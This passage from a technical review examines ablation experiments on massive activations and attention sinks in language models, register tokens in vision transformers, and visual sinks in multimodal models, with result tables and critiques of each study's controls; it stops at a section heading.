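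### Which models collapse

Owen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 18 language models. They computed separate means for massive activations on the first token and on later ones, because the two groups differ greatly in size. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. These are WikiText perplexities for some of the others, with the beginning-of-sequence token included:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
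|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,549.53 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The finding that setting massive activations to their mean is harmless replicates well, but the finding that setting them to zero is harmful does not. Zeroing them raises perplexity into the thousands or far higher in six of the 17 models that have them, and by a factor of 10 to 25 in three more. In the other eight, perplexity on WikiText rises by at most 11%. The claim that language models cannot function without their massive activations therefore holds for the Llama models, which people usually cite, but not in general.

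At its worst, zeroing does more than remove the model's knowledge about the text. Mistral chooses among about 33,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability would result in a perplexity of about 33,000. The zeroed model's perplexity of 26 million means that it assigns the correct token far less probability than blind guessing would. The later layers must be producing confident errors, either because they have lost a constant they need or because they cannot handle the new state.

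Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models collapse. They describe one weak pattern, in which the damage tends to be worse in models whose massive values jump up within the first few layers, stay flat and vanish at the end. In Falcon-2-11B, which tolerates zeroing, the values grow in several steps.

This pattern suggests why some models tolerate the ablation. The experiment zeroes the values only once, where they first appear, so a later step could rebuild them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B, whose massive activations also develop in more than one stage. Blocking a single stage only partly removed the effect on the hidden states, while blocking all of them removed it entirely. Zeroing the values after every layer would show whether the tolerant models need them.

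In Gemma-2-9B, leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token eliminates the massive activations and raises perplexity from 6.38 to 122.60. Zeroing the massive activations while keeping the token raises it only to 7.09. If removing the token does harm because it eliminates the massive activations, zeroing them should do about as much harm, unless later layers restore them. Alternatively, the token may have another function that zeroing the activations leaves intact.

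Falcon-7B shows the opposite mismatch. Evicting the first tokens raised its perplexity by less than 50% in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, but zeroing its massive activations multiplies its perplexity by ten. The two experiments used different texts, but the gap is probably also due to the massive activations that Owen and colleagues saw in Falcon-7B on ordinary words in the middle of a sentence. Eviction leaves those tokens in the cache as long as they are recent, while zeroing removes the massive values from all of them.

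Mistral's results also clarify a finding from the previous section. When Peng and colleagues omitted the beginning-of-sequence token, the model had almost no sink at the first position but performed no worse. Owen and colleagues also omitted that token, and when they set Mistral's massive activations to zero, perplexity rose from 5.00 to 1.8 million. The model evidently still had massive activations without the token. In an example from *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), the massive activations had moved to the first full stop. Mistral can apparently do without a sink at the first position because another token serves as the sink instead.

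### Removing the write that creates the values

Instead of overwriting the massive values, researchers can stop the model from producing them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in an early layer and kept the attention block's:

$$h_0^{(\ell+1)} = h_0^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h_0^{(\ell)}).$$

In LLaMA3-8B, doing this in the first layer kept the beginning-of-sequence token's norm within twice that of the other tokens, instead of the usual hundred times or more. The share of sink heads fell to 0, from between 0.85 and 1.0. This is stronger evidence than the timing comparisons described earlier, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause.

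The edit also changed the geometry of the hidden states. When one token's vector is far larger than the rest, the matrix of all token states is almost one-dimensional, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure as a low entropy of its singular values. In LLaMA3-8B's middle layers, this entropy normally drops to 0.02 bits, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits when the write was removed. The link between massive activations and sinks was less regular in other models, and the paper mentions cases in which sinks persisted even though the states no longer became almost one-dimensional.

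Removing a write is also zero ablation, applied to the block's output instead of the hidden state. It leaves the token's hidden state at an ordinary size, which looks less extreme than setting some of its values to zero, but the sequence as a whole is just as far from what the later layers of LLaMA3-8B were trained on, because it no longer contains a sink. The edit also discards anything else the block would have written to that token. Since the experiment measures attention and entropy, it shows what the massive activations cause inside the network, but not how much the model depends on them.

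Oh and colleagues measured how a related edit to the weights affects performance. In Llama-3-8B, they found that the massive values originate in the feed-forward block of the second layer. If so, removing what the first layer writes may work indirectly, by altering the state that triggers the second layer. The feed-forward block expands each state into a longer intermediate vector, computing each entry from one row of each of two weight matrices. They picked the five entries that are largest for the beginning-of-sequence token and set the corresponding rows of both matrices to zero. In a second test, they zeroed all the other rows instead.

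| Model | Perplexity, intact | Five rows zeroed | Only those five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 | 7,707.05 | 6.89 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 | 1,134.77 | 5.81 |

The figures are averages over three collections of text. The five rows make up about 0.0005% of the 8B model's weights, yet losing them does far more damage than losing several thousand times as many weights from the same two matrices. In Llama models up to 13B, keeping a single row of each matrix brought accuracy on multiple-choice tasks close to its original level.

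This comparison improves on the control with median-sized activations because the harmless edit changes far more weights than the harmful one. It also tests whether the massive values are sufficient, and a block that can do little except write them still supports most of the model's performance. However, the edits affect every token, so some of the damage from zeroing the five rows could come from tokens other than the sink. The comparison is also no better than Sun and colleagues' design at separating the loss of a useful constant from the harm of an unfamiliar state.

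### Loosening the constant

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that the constancy of these states is a drawback, because a first token with the same key in every text leaves attention less able to adapt to the input. It proposes a remedy, WeMask, which zeroes the coordinates of the first token's attention input that have the largest learned scales in the preceding RMSNorm.

The average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks rose from 64.43 to 64.91 when 10% of the coordinates were masked in all layers after the massive activations appear. The paper describes the improvements as consistent, but they are small, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed. Applying the mask to an already fine-tuned Llama model lowered all five scores slightly, while fine-tuning with the mask on raised three and lowered two. Even in Qwen3-4B, whether masking helped on StrategyQA depends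 on which baseline is correct, because the paper gives the unmasked score as 64.15 in one place and 65.15 in another, and the best masked score is 64.63.

WeMask also probably doesn't loosen the constant much. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations, at the same rates, cut accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80.30% to 49.24%, which is no better than guessing. WeMask can remove 70% of the coordinates with accuracy still at 81.01%. If its mask covered the massive coordinates, accuracy should have fallen in the same way. It seems more likely that those coordinates have small learned scales and so are not masked, which would leave the dominant direction of the state largely intact.

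A masking rate of 100% sets the first token's whole attention input to zero in every layer after the massive activations appear, and the average score falls from 64.43 to 37.89. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with the full mask on from the start, the average was 62.24. Training thus made up more than nine-tenths of the drop, even though the first token's attention input in those layers was still zero.

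This experiment comes closest to separating the two effects of zeroing. If these tasks required that particular constant, fine-tuning without it should not have helped so much. Most of the damage seems to arise because the later layers were trained with the constant present. The recovery was less complete in mathematics, where the model trained with the full mask scored 14.59% on grade-school problems, compared with 20.26% after ordinary fine-tuning. That result is harder to interpret because the mask was applied in only one layer during testing but in all the later layers during training.

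Fine-tuning may also have turned another token into a sink. In that case the model would still depend on having a sink, but not in the first position. Measuring the attention on the second token and the first full stop after fine-tuning would show whether this happened.

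## Replacing register tokens in vision transformers

Registers in a vision transformer allow a replacement test that a language model's opening token often doesn't, because each block can add information about the image to a register, so its final state can vary between images. Replacing the registers with those from a different image therefore tests whether the rest of the network uses that information.

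### Overwriting the registers after every block

Parodi and colleagues ran this test on DINOv3 and on a version of DINOv2 trained with four registers, and compared them with the original DINOv2, which has none. They used each model in a small size (21 million parameters) and a base size (86 million), both with 12 blocks. They kept the weights frozen, and the scores measure how well simple methods can use the final states.

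The researchers overwrote all four registers after every block in one of four ways. Zeroing sets them to zero. Mean replacement uses the average state at that layer over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Noise replacement uses random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real states in each coordinate. Shuffling gives each image the registers of another image in the same batch, with a new permutation at every layer.

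They measured the damage mainly on three tasks. For classification, they trained a linear classifier on 40,000 photographs to predict one of 1,000 categories from the class token's final state, then tested it on another 10,000. For segmentation, a linear classifier assigned each patch to one of 21 categories, and the score was the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. For correspondence, they took two differently cropped and recoloured views of one photograph and, without a classifier, matched each patch to the patch with the most similar state in the other view. A match counted as correct if it was within one patch of the true location.

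These are the results for the small models. The last column is the average cosine similarity between a patch's final state with and without the intervention.

| Model | Registers | Classification (%) | Correspondence (%) | Segmentation (%) | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | intact | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| | zero | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
| | mean | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
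| | noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
| | shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3 | intact | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| | zero | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| | mean | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| | noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| | shuffled | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Only zeroing the registers does serious harm. For classification in DINOv2 with registers, the content effect is 0.3 points and the presence effect is 18.6. In the base models, zeroing also lowers classification accuracy, by 19.3 points in DINOv2 with registers and 36.5 in DINOv3, while the other replacements change no score by more than 0.8. With 10,000 test photographs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so the experiment rules out a large content effect but not one of a few tenths of a point.

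Sun and colleagues had already run the mean replacement on DINOv2 with registers in 2024. They fixed every register at every layer to its average over 10,000 training photographs and measured ImageNet accuracy:

| Size | Intact | Registers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The small model scores higher here than in the later study, probably because Parodi and colleagues trained their classifier on only 40 photographs per category. Sun and colleagues got the same result with masked autoencoders, which are vision models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. These models have one spare token that acts as a register if the classifier reads only the patches. Setting that token to a fixed value did not change accuracy, which stayed at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7% for the three model sizes.

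Parodi and colleagues write that earlier register studies had used zeroing without such controls, but they overlook this older test. Their study adds shuffling, the two patch-level tasks, DINOv3 and a direct comparison with zeroing. The older test covers much larger models, including the giant one, where one register receives most of the class token's attention. That register is a sink in the full sense, whereas the four registers of the small DINOv2 together get only 17.9% of the class token's attention in the last layer.

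### Zeros and means remove the same image content

A register with a fixed state has a fixed key and value at each layer. Call them $k'_r$ and $v'_r$. The output of an attention head for token $i$ is then

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}v_j+\sum_{r=1}^{4} e^{q_i\cdot k'_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,v'_r}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}+\sum_{r=1}^{4} e^{q_i\cdot k'_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}},$$

where $j$ runs over the class token and the patches and $s_{ij}$ is the usual attention score. Nothing in the register terms depends on the image except the query $q_i$, which belongs to the token doing the attending. Sun and colleagues point out that a model with fixed registers is therefore equivalent to one with explicit attention biases.

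The formula also covers zeroing, because a zeroed register has a constant key and value too. LayerNorm's learned shift determines both, and they are the same for all four registers. Zeroing and mean replacement therefore remove the same information about the image and differ only in the constants they leave behind. The 36.7-point accuracy gap between them in DINOv3 must come from the difference between those constants.

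This makes the central claim of Parodi and colleagues very secure for the tasks they measured. Mean replacement lets no information about the image pass through the registers, and the scores don't change. Overwriting the registers after every block prevents later blocks from restoring what an earlier edit removed. They list editing all the layers together as a limitation, since editing one layer at a time might reveal dependencies specific to that layer. For mean replacement, such a dependency would have to cancel out across layers to leave the scores unchanged.

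The same design makes zeroing unusually harsh because it resets the registers to zero after every block, erasing any values the block rebuilt. When Owen and colleagues zeroed massive activations once and left the later layers alone, several language models were barely affected, perhaps because those layers rebuilt the values. Zeroing the registers at a single layer might do much less damage.

Besides being plausible, the three harmless replacements all keep the average state $\mu$, either alone or with some variation around it. Zeroing is the only intervention that removes it, so the experiment doesn't show how close to $\mu$ a replacement must be to be harmless. Swapping the four registers' averages with one another, or substituting a random vector of the usual length, would begin to answer that.

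Another weakness of shuffling, which the researchers acknowledge, is that its strength depends on the other images in the batch. If a batch contained many photographs of the same category, an image would often receive registers from its own category, and the shuffle would preserve some of the information it was meant to disrupt. Mean replacement doesn't have this problem, so the main result doesn't depend on how they composed the batches.

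### Why zeroing does so much damage

Parodi and colleagues attribute the damage to off-distribution states. In their account, zeros at the register positions disturb the attention in the next block, which disturbs the input to the block after it, and the disturbance grows through later blocks.

As a control, they zeroed four randomly chosen patches instead of the registers. This lowered classification accuracy by 0.5 points in the small DINOv3 and by 1.0 in the small DINOv2 with registers. According to the published supplement, the base DINOv3 lost 2.3 points and the base DINOv2 with registers lost none. Zeroing four random patches is therefore not enough to break the network.

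But the four random patches replaced in the control receive much less attention than the registers, which get 29.1% of the class token's attention in the small DINOv3's last layer. Even if all the rest went to the 196 patches, four of them would get about 1.4% on average. The control therefore changes about one twentieth as much of the class token's attention input, so we would expect it to do less harm whatever registers do.

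The researchers also zeroed the class token after every block, which provides a better comparison. In both small models with registers, this lowered correspondence and segmentation by less than a point. DINOv3's segmentation score was 78.5% with or without the zeroing. Zeroing a token at every layer therefore doesn't necessarily disturb the patches. The harm depends on how much the other tokens use the state it loses, which suggests that the patches do use the registers' constant.

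To measure the disturbance, Parodi and colleagues compared attention weights with and without each intervention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of weights $p$ and $q$ with average $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$, this is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}.$$

It is 0 when the weights are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. These are the last-layer averages over 1,000 photographs:

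| Intervention | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers set to zero | 0.144 | 0.177 |
| Registers set to mean | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Class token set to zero | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The divergence under zeroing is 0 in the bottom layer, where the input is still unchanged, and increases with depth. The researchers interpret this increase as a cascade, but it could also have another cause. The registers receive little attention in the early layers and much more in the late ones, so overwriting them would change late attention patterns more even if no disturbance carried over from one block to the next.

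By a rough calculation, this could explain more than half of the 0.177 divergence reported for DINOv3. If zeroing made the registers lose all of their 29.1% in the last layer and the other weights grew in proportion, the divergence would be 0.11. The averages don't show how much of the divergence arises in each layer, so tracing a cascade would require intervening at a single layer.

In *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, a blog post about the same models, Parodi reports the effect of zeroing the four registers both one at a time and all together. The four separate losses in classification accuracy add up to 5.2 points in DINOv2 with registers and 7.0 in DINOv3. Zeroing all four together lowers accuracy by 18.9 and 36.6 points, respectively. Parodi takes this as a sign that the registers work as a coordinated system. But the same pattern would appear if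 the remaining registers took over the attention that the zeroed one had lost, or if several off-distribution states did more damage together than separately.

### How much the replacements change

The harmless replacements might be harmless because they barely change the model's representations. Parodi and colleagues reject this explanation, citing the patch similarities as evidence that the replacements "genuinely perturb internal representations". This is hard to accept for DINOv3, where a cosine of 0.998 or 0.999 corresponds to an angle of about 3°, compared with 54° under zeroing. A classifier that reads patches turned by only 3° will give almost the same answers.

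DINOv2 with registers is the more informative case because the replacements turn the patch states by about 17°, yet the scores change by less than a point. The registers' contents evidently affect the patches, but not in a way that matters for these tasks.

A similarity near 1 also means less in DINOv3, because its patches are less varied. The researchers measure this variety with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the patch similarity matrix's normalised eigenvalues, which roughly counts the directions that the patches occupy. It is 13.5 in the small DINOv2, 8.7 in the version with registers and 4.0 in DINOv3. If two different patches of the same photograph often have a cosine of 0.9 or more, a drop to 0.998 is a larger change than it looks, but the paper doesn't report the typical cosine between patches.

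Patch similarity also measures how much the replacement affects other tokens, not how much it changes the registers. DINOv3's patches could stay the same because the registers hardly differ between photographs, or because those differences barely affect the patches. Only the second would be a finding about how the network uses registers. Reporting how much each register's state changed would distinguish the two.

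### What the classifiers had learned

The meaning of the drop in classification accuracy depends on whether the researchers trained the linear classifiers on the intact network's states or on the zeroed network's. A classifier trained on intact states detects each category along particular directions, so if zeroing the registers rotates the class token's state, the information may survive in a form that this classifier can't use. If they trained a new classifier on the zeroed network's states, a drop means that the information has become harder for any linear classifier to extract.

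The paper and its supplement give the optimiser, the number of passes through the data and the split between training and test photographs, but not which states the classifiers were trained on.

One result weakly suggests that the researchers retrained the classifiers after zeroing the registers. They also tested classifiers at intermediate layers, and in DINOv3, zeroing the registers improved accuracy there but reduced it in the last layers. A classifier trained on intact states would be unlikely to do better on states it had never seen.

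The retrieval results, by contrast, fit a shifted readout. The task is to find the second view of a photograph among 2,000 photographs by comparing class tokens directly. Zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 lowered the retrieval score by only 0.6 points, but the classification score by 18.9. The class token must still contain enough information to tell photographs apart. However, retrieval is also much easier than classification, since two views of one photograph share colours and textures that are of little use for identifying its category.

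Correspondence avoids the question because it compares patches with other patches from the same modified network. Zeroing the registers lowered correspondence scores by 4.8 points in DINOv2 with registers and 21.1 in DINOv3. On SPair-71k, a harder benchmark which involves matching points between photographs of different objects of the same kind, the losses were 9.5 and 18.8 points. Zeroing therefore damages the patch states, and at least part of the harm does not come from the classifier.

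Whether the researchers trained a new classifier for each condition also matters for the harmless replacements. If they did, the classifier could have compensated for a shift in the states, and the stable accuracies would show only that the information is still there. If they reused the old classifier, the states must have stayed nearly the same along the directions it uses, which is a stronger result. The distinction matters little in DINOv3, where the patch states barely change, but it could matter in DINOv2 with registers.

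### The class token as a control

As another check that their replacements can reveal dependence on content, Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its mean. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as when they zeroed it. They conclude that the class token's content is specific to the image and that only registers tolerate replacement.

This result is partly guaranteed. The classifier reads the class token, and the intervention makes that token the same for every photograph, so the classifier must give the same answer every time. That answer is right once in 1,000 if the categories are equally common. This would happen in any network, whatever role the class token played in the computation. A classifier that read the registers would fail in the same way if they were replaced with their means.

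The control confirms that the software overwrites what it is supposed to, but it can't show whether the other tokens need the class token's content. One could test that by replacing the class token with its mean and measuring performance on segmentation, which uses only the patch tokens.

The researchers also conclude that registers shield the patches from depending on the class token. Zeroing the class token lowers segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7% in the small DINOv2 without registers, but does almost nothing in the models with registers. This conclusion has the same gap, because they report mean replacement of the class token only for classification. The 37-point drop in segmentation could therefore reflect the loss of information about the whole image or the loss of a constant. The paper's other controls resolve this ambiguity for registers. The difference between the models is real in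 either case, but it is less certain what the patches of DINOv2 were getting from the class token.

### Class information that the network doesn't need

Registers contain much information about the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* trained linear classifiers on single tokens of the large DINOv2. A trained register gave 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the class token's 85.6% and well above the 73.3% from a patch in the centre of the image. When Sun and colleagues set all the registers of the large DINOv2 to fixed values, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The model therefore doesn't need the image information in its registers for classification, even though a register contains nearly everything needed to identify the object.

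The two results are compatible because a classifier trained on a register measures what information can be extracted from it, while the ablation measures how much the rest of the network depends on the register. The class token attends to the patches directly, so it can gather the same information without the register.

The per-register figures in Parodi's post suggest why so little of the content matters. In the small DINOv2 with registers, three registers each allow 61–64% accuracy, but they receive less than 2% of the class token's last-layer attention between them. The fourth receives 16.1%, and its state most resembles dark, featureless patches. In DINOv3, one register gets 21.1% of the attention and allows only 3.0% accuracy, while another allows 50.1%. The registers that attract the most attention are thus poor sources of class information, as one would expect of sinks. (The paper's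 supplement instead describes the most disruptive register in DINOv2 as the one with the most class information. The post calls the same register a low-accuracy outlier, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.)

In DINOv3, most of the class information that a linear classifier can find appears when the network has little or no computation left to use it. Through the ninth block, the classifier reaches at most 14% accuracy from any single token. From the most informative register, it reaches 28.9% after the eleventh block and 50.1% after the twelfth, which is the last. The model discards its registers at the output, so it cannot use whatever they gain in that final block.

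The post recommends including registers among the extracted features because they are "load-bearing". They may well be useful features, since a classifier can get a lot of information from them, but the damage from zeroing them isn't evidence of this, because none of the tasks uses a register's final state.

Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to frozen features. Fine-tuning could teach the network to use the content it now ignores, and they say that generating images and learning from a few examples might require that content.

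### Registers without training

If a register's content doesn't matter, it should be possible to add one to a model that never had any. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* does this by moving the high-norm states from the image patches to an extra token. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward block have consistently large activations on the patches that become outliers. The method appends a token that is initially all zeros, copies the highest activation of each of these neurons to it, and sets those neurons to zero on every other token.

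The high norms then appear on the extra token and vanish from the patches. With this one untrained register, the large DINOv2 kept its ImageNet accuracy of 86.3%, and its segmentation score on the ADE20k benchmark rose from 48.2 to 49.1. The version trained with four registers scored 86.7% on ImageNet and 49.1 on ADE20k. The token's initial value made no significant difference.

This work shows that the extra token needs no learned starting value. Parodi and colleagues cite it as a sign that register content may not be critical, which is a slightly different claim. The token does gain content by the end of the network, where a linear classifier can read the object's category from it with 84.5% accuracy, a little better than from a trained register. The experiment doesn't show whether the network uses that information, whereas mean replacement can show this for trained registers.

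A variant of the edit gives better evidence that the network needs something in that role. When the researchers set the same neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activity to an extra token, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from category names dropped by about 20%. These neurons are nearly inactive on most patches anyway, so the edit, unlike writing zeros into a register, doesn't put any single token in a strange state. The drop is therefore harder to dismiss as a reaction to an implausible vector, although the later blocks were never trained on images in which no token has a high norm.

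### Replacing is not removing

The replacement experiments show that these networks don't need the registers' image-specific content, but not that they could run without registers, because four tokens with roughly the usual keys and values remain in every harmless condition. Zeroing doesn't test removal either, since a zeroed register still receives a share of the attention.

Masking comes closer, because it deletes a token's term from the softmax, as cache eviction does in a language model. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) masked high-norm tokens in a large CLIP model, where two or three usually form per image. When they masked the most prominent sink in the middle layers and reran those layers, another patch acquired a high norm and became the sink. When they masked that patch too, another replaced it, and the replacements appeared in a fairly regular order.

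If DINOv3 behaved the same way, masking its registers might turn some of its patches into sinks. The drop in accuracy would then measure how well patches can substitute for registers, including the effect of any local information those patches lost. It could be much smaller than the 36.6-point drop from zeroing.

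## Removing sinks among image tokens

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, can contain both kinds of sink described so far. A vision encoder turns the picture into patch states, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that the language model can process as tokens. The input is usually a system prompt, then the image tokens, then the question. The language model has its own sink, normally at or near the first token, and in many models a few image tokens also attract heavy attention. Removing these visual sinks often does little apparent harm, but most of the experiments leave the text sink in place.

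### Masking visual sinks in LLaVA

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model descends from LLaMA2-7B. A few image patches unrelated to the text received high attention whichever word the model was processing. The hidden states of these patches had very large values in the same two coordinates where LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on its first token. Kang and colleagues counted an image token as a sink if the larger of its values in those two coordinates was at least 20 times the root mean square of its hidden state.

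They then set the attention scores from text tokens to visual sinks to minus infinity, which makes the weights exactly zero. Like cache eviction, this deletes the sinks' terms from the softmax, although here only the text tokens lose access to them. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. The test used POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, on which the intact model is right 84.8% of the time. Masking the sinks had little effect, while masking random tokens reduced performance significantly. (The paper shows the size of both effects only in a chart.)

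The random-token control does not fully match the sink mask, because visual sinks stay in roughly the same places from layer to layer, while Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens at every layer. If they masked eight tokens in each of 32 layers, the random mask would cover about 208 of the 576 image tokens at least once. That is far more of the image than the sink mask would cover, although each token would be hidden in only a few layers. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and that forcing attention weights to zero puts the model off-distribution.

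A separate measurement of the vector that each image token adds to the text tokens' states supports their conclusion. They found that the vectors from sinks were much shorter than the average image token's. Masking sinks therefore removes little from the output directly, and the remaining question is what happens to the attention they received.

### Other sinks take over the attention

Suppose that a text token gives weight $a$ to the visual sinks and $t$ to the text sinks. Masking the visual sinks divides every remaining weight by $1-a$, so the text sinks gain

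$$\frac{t}{1-a}-t = a\,\frac{t}{1-a}.$$

The text sinks thus receive a fraction $t/(1-a)$ of the freed attention, which is their share of the remaining weight. If they already held nearly all of that weight, they receive nearly all of the freed attention. This follows from the softmax and doesn't require a mechanism that detects or repairs the damage.

*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports this in one example from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The visual sinks held 0.0534 of the attention, and when the researchers removed them, sinks in the system prompt gained 0.0505, or 95% of that amount. Deleting a weight of 0.0534 multiplies the other weights by only 1.056, so removing such a visual sink barely raises the attention to non-sink tokens, which the main sink keeps low.

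The text sink can't do this in the bottom layer. *VisiPruner* also reports masking all image tokens in chosen layers, so that the text couldn't attend to the image there. Masking them in layer 1 alone lowered the average score over four benchmarks and two LLaVA models from 72.6 to 65.2, while masking them in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1.

A replacement test shows that the loss in layer 1 isn't a loss of visual information. Instead of deleting the attention to the image, the researchers moved all of it onto a single image token. These are the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes:

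| Layers edited | Intact | All image tokens masked | Attention merged onto one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 61.95 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 61.95 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 61.95 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

Hiding 575 of the 576 image tokens in the first two layers did not lower the score, as long as one remained to receive the attention. The choice of token made little difference, with scores between 61.55 and 61.98 for the four positions tested. Almost all of the 4.5-point loss is therefore a presence effect. In layers 9 to 15, merging made the results worse, which fits the researchers' view that text tokens draw information from the image tokens in those layers.

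*VisiPruner* attributes the special role of layer 1 to the value vectors of image and text tokens, which differ markedly in that layer. Another likely reason is that the text sink hasn't formed by layer 1. In LLaMA2-7B the massive activations first appear in layer 2, so in layer 1 the freed attention would go to ordinary words instead of to a sink token that contributes almost nothing.

The same paper masked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention. Masking them in the first two layers changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score by less than 0.1, but masking them in layers 9 to 15 lowered the score from 61.95 to 54.09. Masking the least attended 10% in those middle layers left the score at 61.93. High attention alone therefore doesn't show that a token can be removed without hurting performance. A test of sink removal needs another way to tell sinks from patches the model uses.

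### Sinks from the encoder and from the language model

Some image tokens are already unusual when they enter the language model. They come from high-norm patches that form inside many vision encoders and pass through the projector with the rest of the image. Others look ordinary at first and become sinks when one of the language model's feed-forward blocks writes massive values to them.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, separated encoder sinks from language-model sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They counted a token as an encoder sink if its norm exceeded 75 in the last layer of CLIP, the vision encoder, and identified language-model sinks by Kang and colleagues' criterion. The two groups were largely distinct, and the language model gave the encoder sinks little attention. The language-model sinks began to behave as sinks only after layer 2, whose feed-forward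 block turned their states towards that of the beginning-of-sequence token.

The researchers deleted each group from the input and measured the average score over four types of benchmark. It was 52.7 for the intact model, 52.7 without the language-model sinks, 52.8 without the encoder sinks and 52.8 without either. The score did not fall when both were deleted, so the test gave no sign that either kind had been compensating for the loss of the other. But the attention that the language-model sinks had received moved to sinks in the system prompt, as in *VisiPruner*, so these text sinks may have compensated for the loss of both kinds.

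They also tried preventing the language-model sinks from forming by skipping layer 2's feed-forward block for those tokens. The average was again 52.8. This method keeps the sink tokens in the sequence and doesn't directly edit the other tokens, so it's reassuring that the result matches the one from deletion.

The paper concludes that encoder sinks are redundant placeholders, contrary to the earlier view that they store information about the whole image. Part of its evidence is that the average encoder-sink state of one image has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with that of any other. This is weaker evidence than the deletion, because a cosine of 0.99 still allows an angle of 8°, and a large component common to all images can hide a small one that identifies the image. Darcet and colleagues did find information about the whole image in DINOv2's high-norm tokens. As with registers, an encoder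 sink may hold information that the rest of the system doesn't need.

### Which models have visual sinks

Much of the work on removing visual sinks uses LLaVA-1.5, a borderline case for massive activations on image tokens. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) looked for these activations in 25 multimodal models, using 300 photographs for each. They used nearly the same definition as Sun and colleagues and excluded tokens that already had massive values when they came from the encoder. Ten models formed massive activations on image tokens, on between 1.7% and 100% of images. The other fifteen never did, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose largest value was 877 times the median, below the required 1,000 times.

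Kang and colleagues' criterion gives different results because it compares a value only with the rest of the same token's state. In a state with 4,096 entries, a value reaches 20 times the root mean square when it accounts for about a tenth of the state's squared length. Ngnawé and colleagues found that this threshold selected 83–100% of image tokens in 21 of their 25 models. It presumably selected far fewer in Kang and colleagues' masking test, because otherwise the sink mask and the random mask would have covered nearly the same tokens and done similar damage. But a study that applies the threshold to another model without checking how many tokens it selects could mask most of the image.

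Results for Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used family, show how much depends on the particular model:

| Qwen2.5-VL | Images with a visual massive activation | Largest ratio to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0% | 171 |
| 7B | 0% | 237 |
| 32B | 52% | 5,278 |
| 72B | 0% | 520 |

An experiment that removes visual massive activations would therefore have nothing to remove in three of the four model sizes. Those models could still have encoder sinks, which the count excludes, or attention sinks without massive activations, which Ngnawé and colleagues saw in some of the fifteen models.

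Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured attention directly and found a related pattern. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention on the image and lay outside the object the question was about. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder, but InternVL3-8B uses a Qwen2.5 language model and InternVL3.5-8B uses a Qwen3 one. Sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The language model seems to matter more than the encoder here, although the two models also differ in their multimodal training.

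### Removing only the pull on attention

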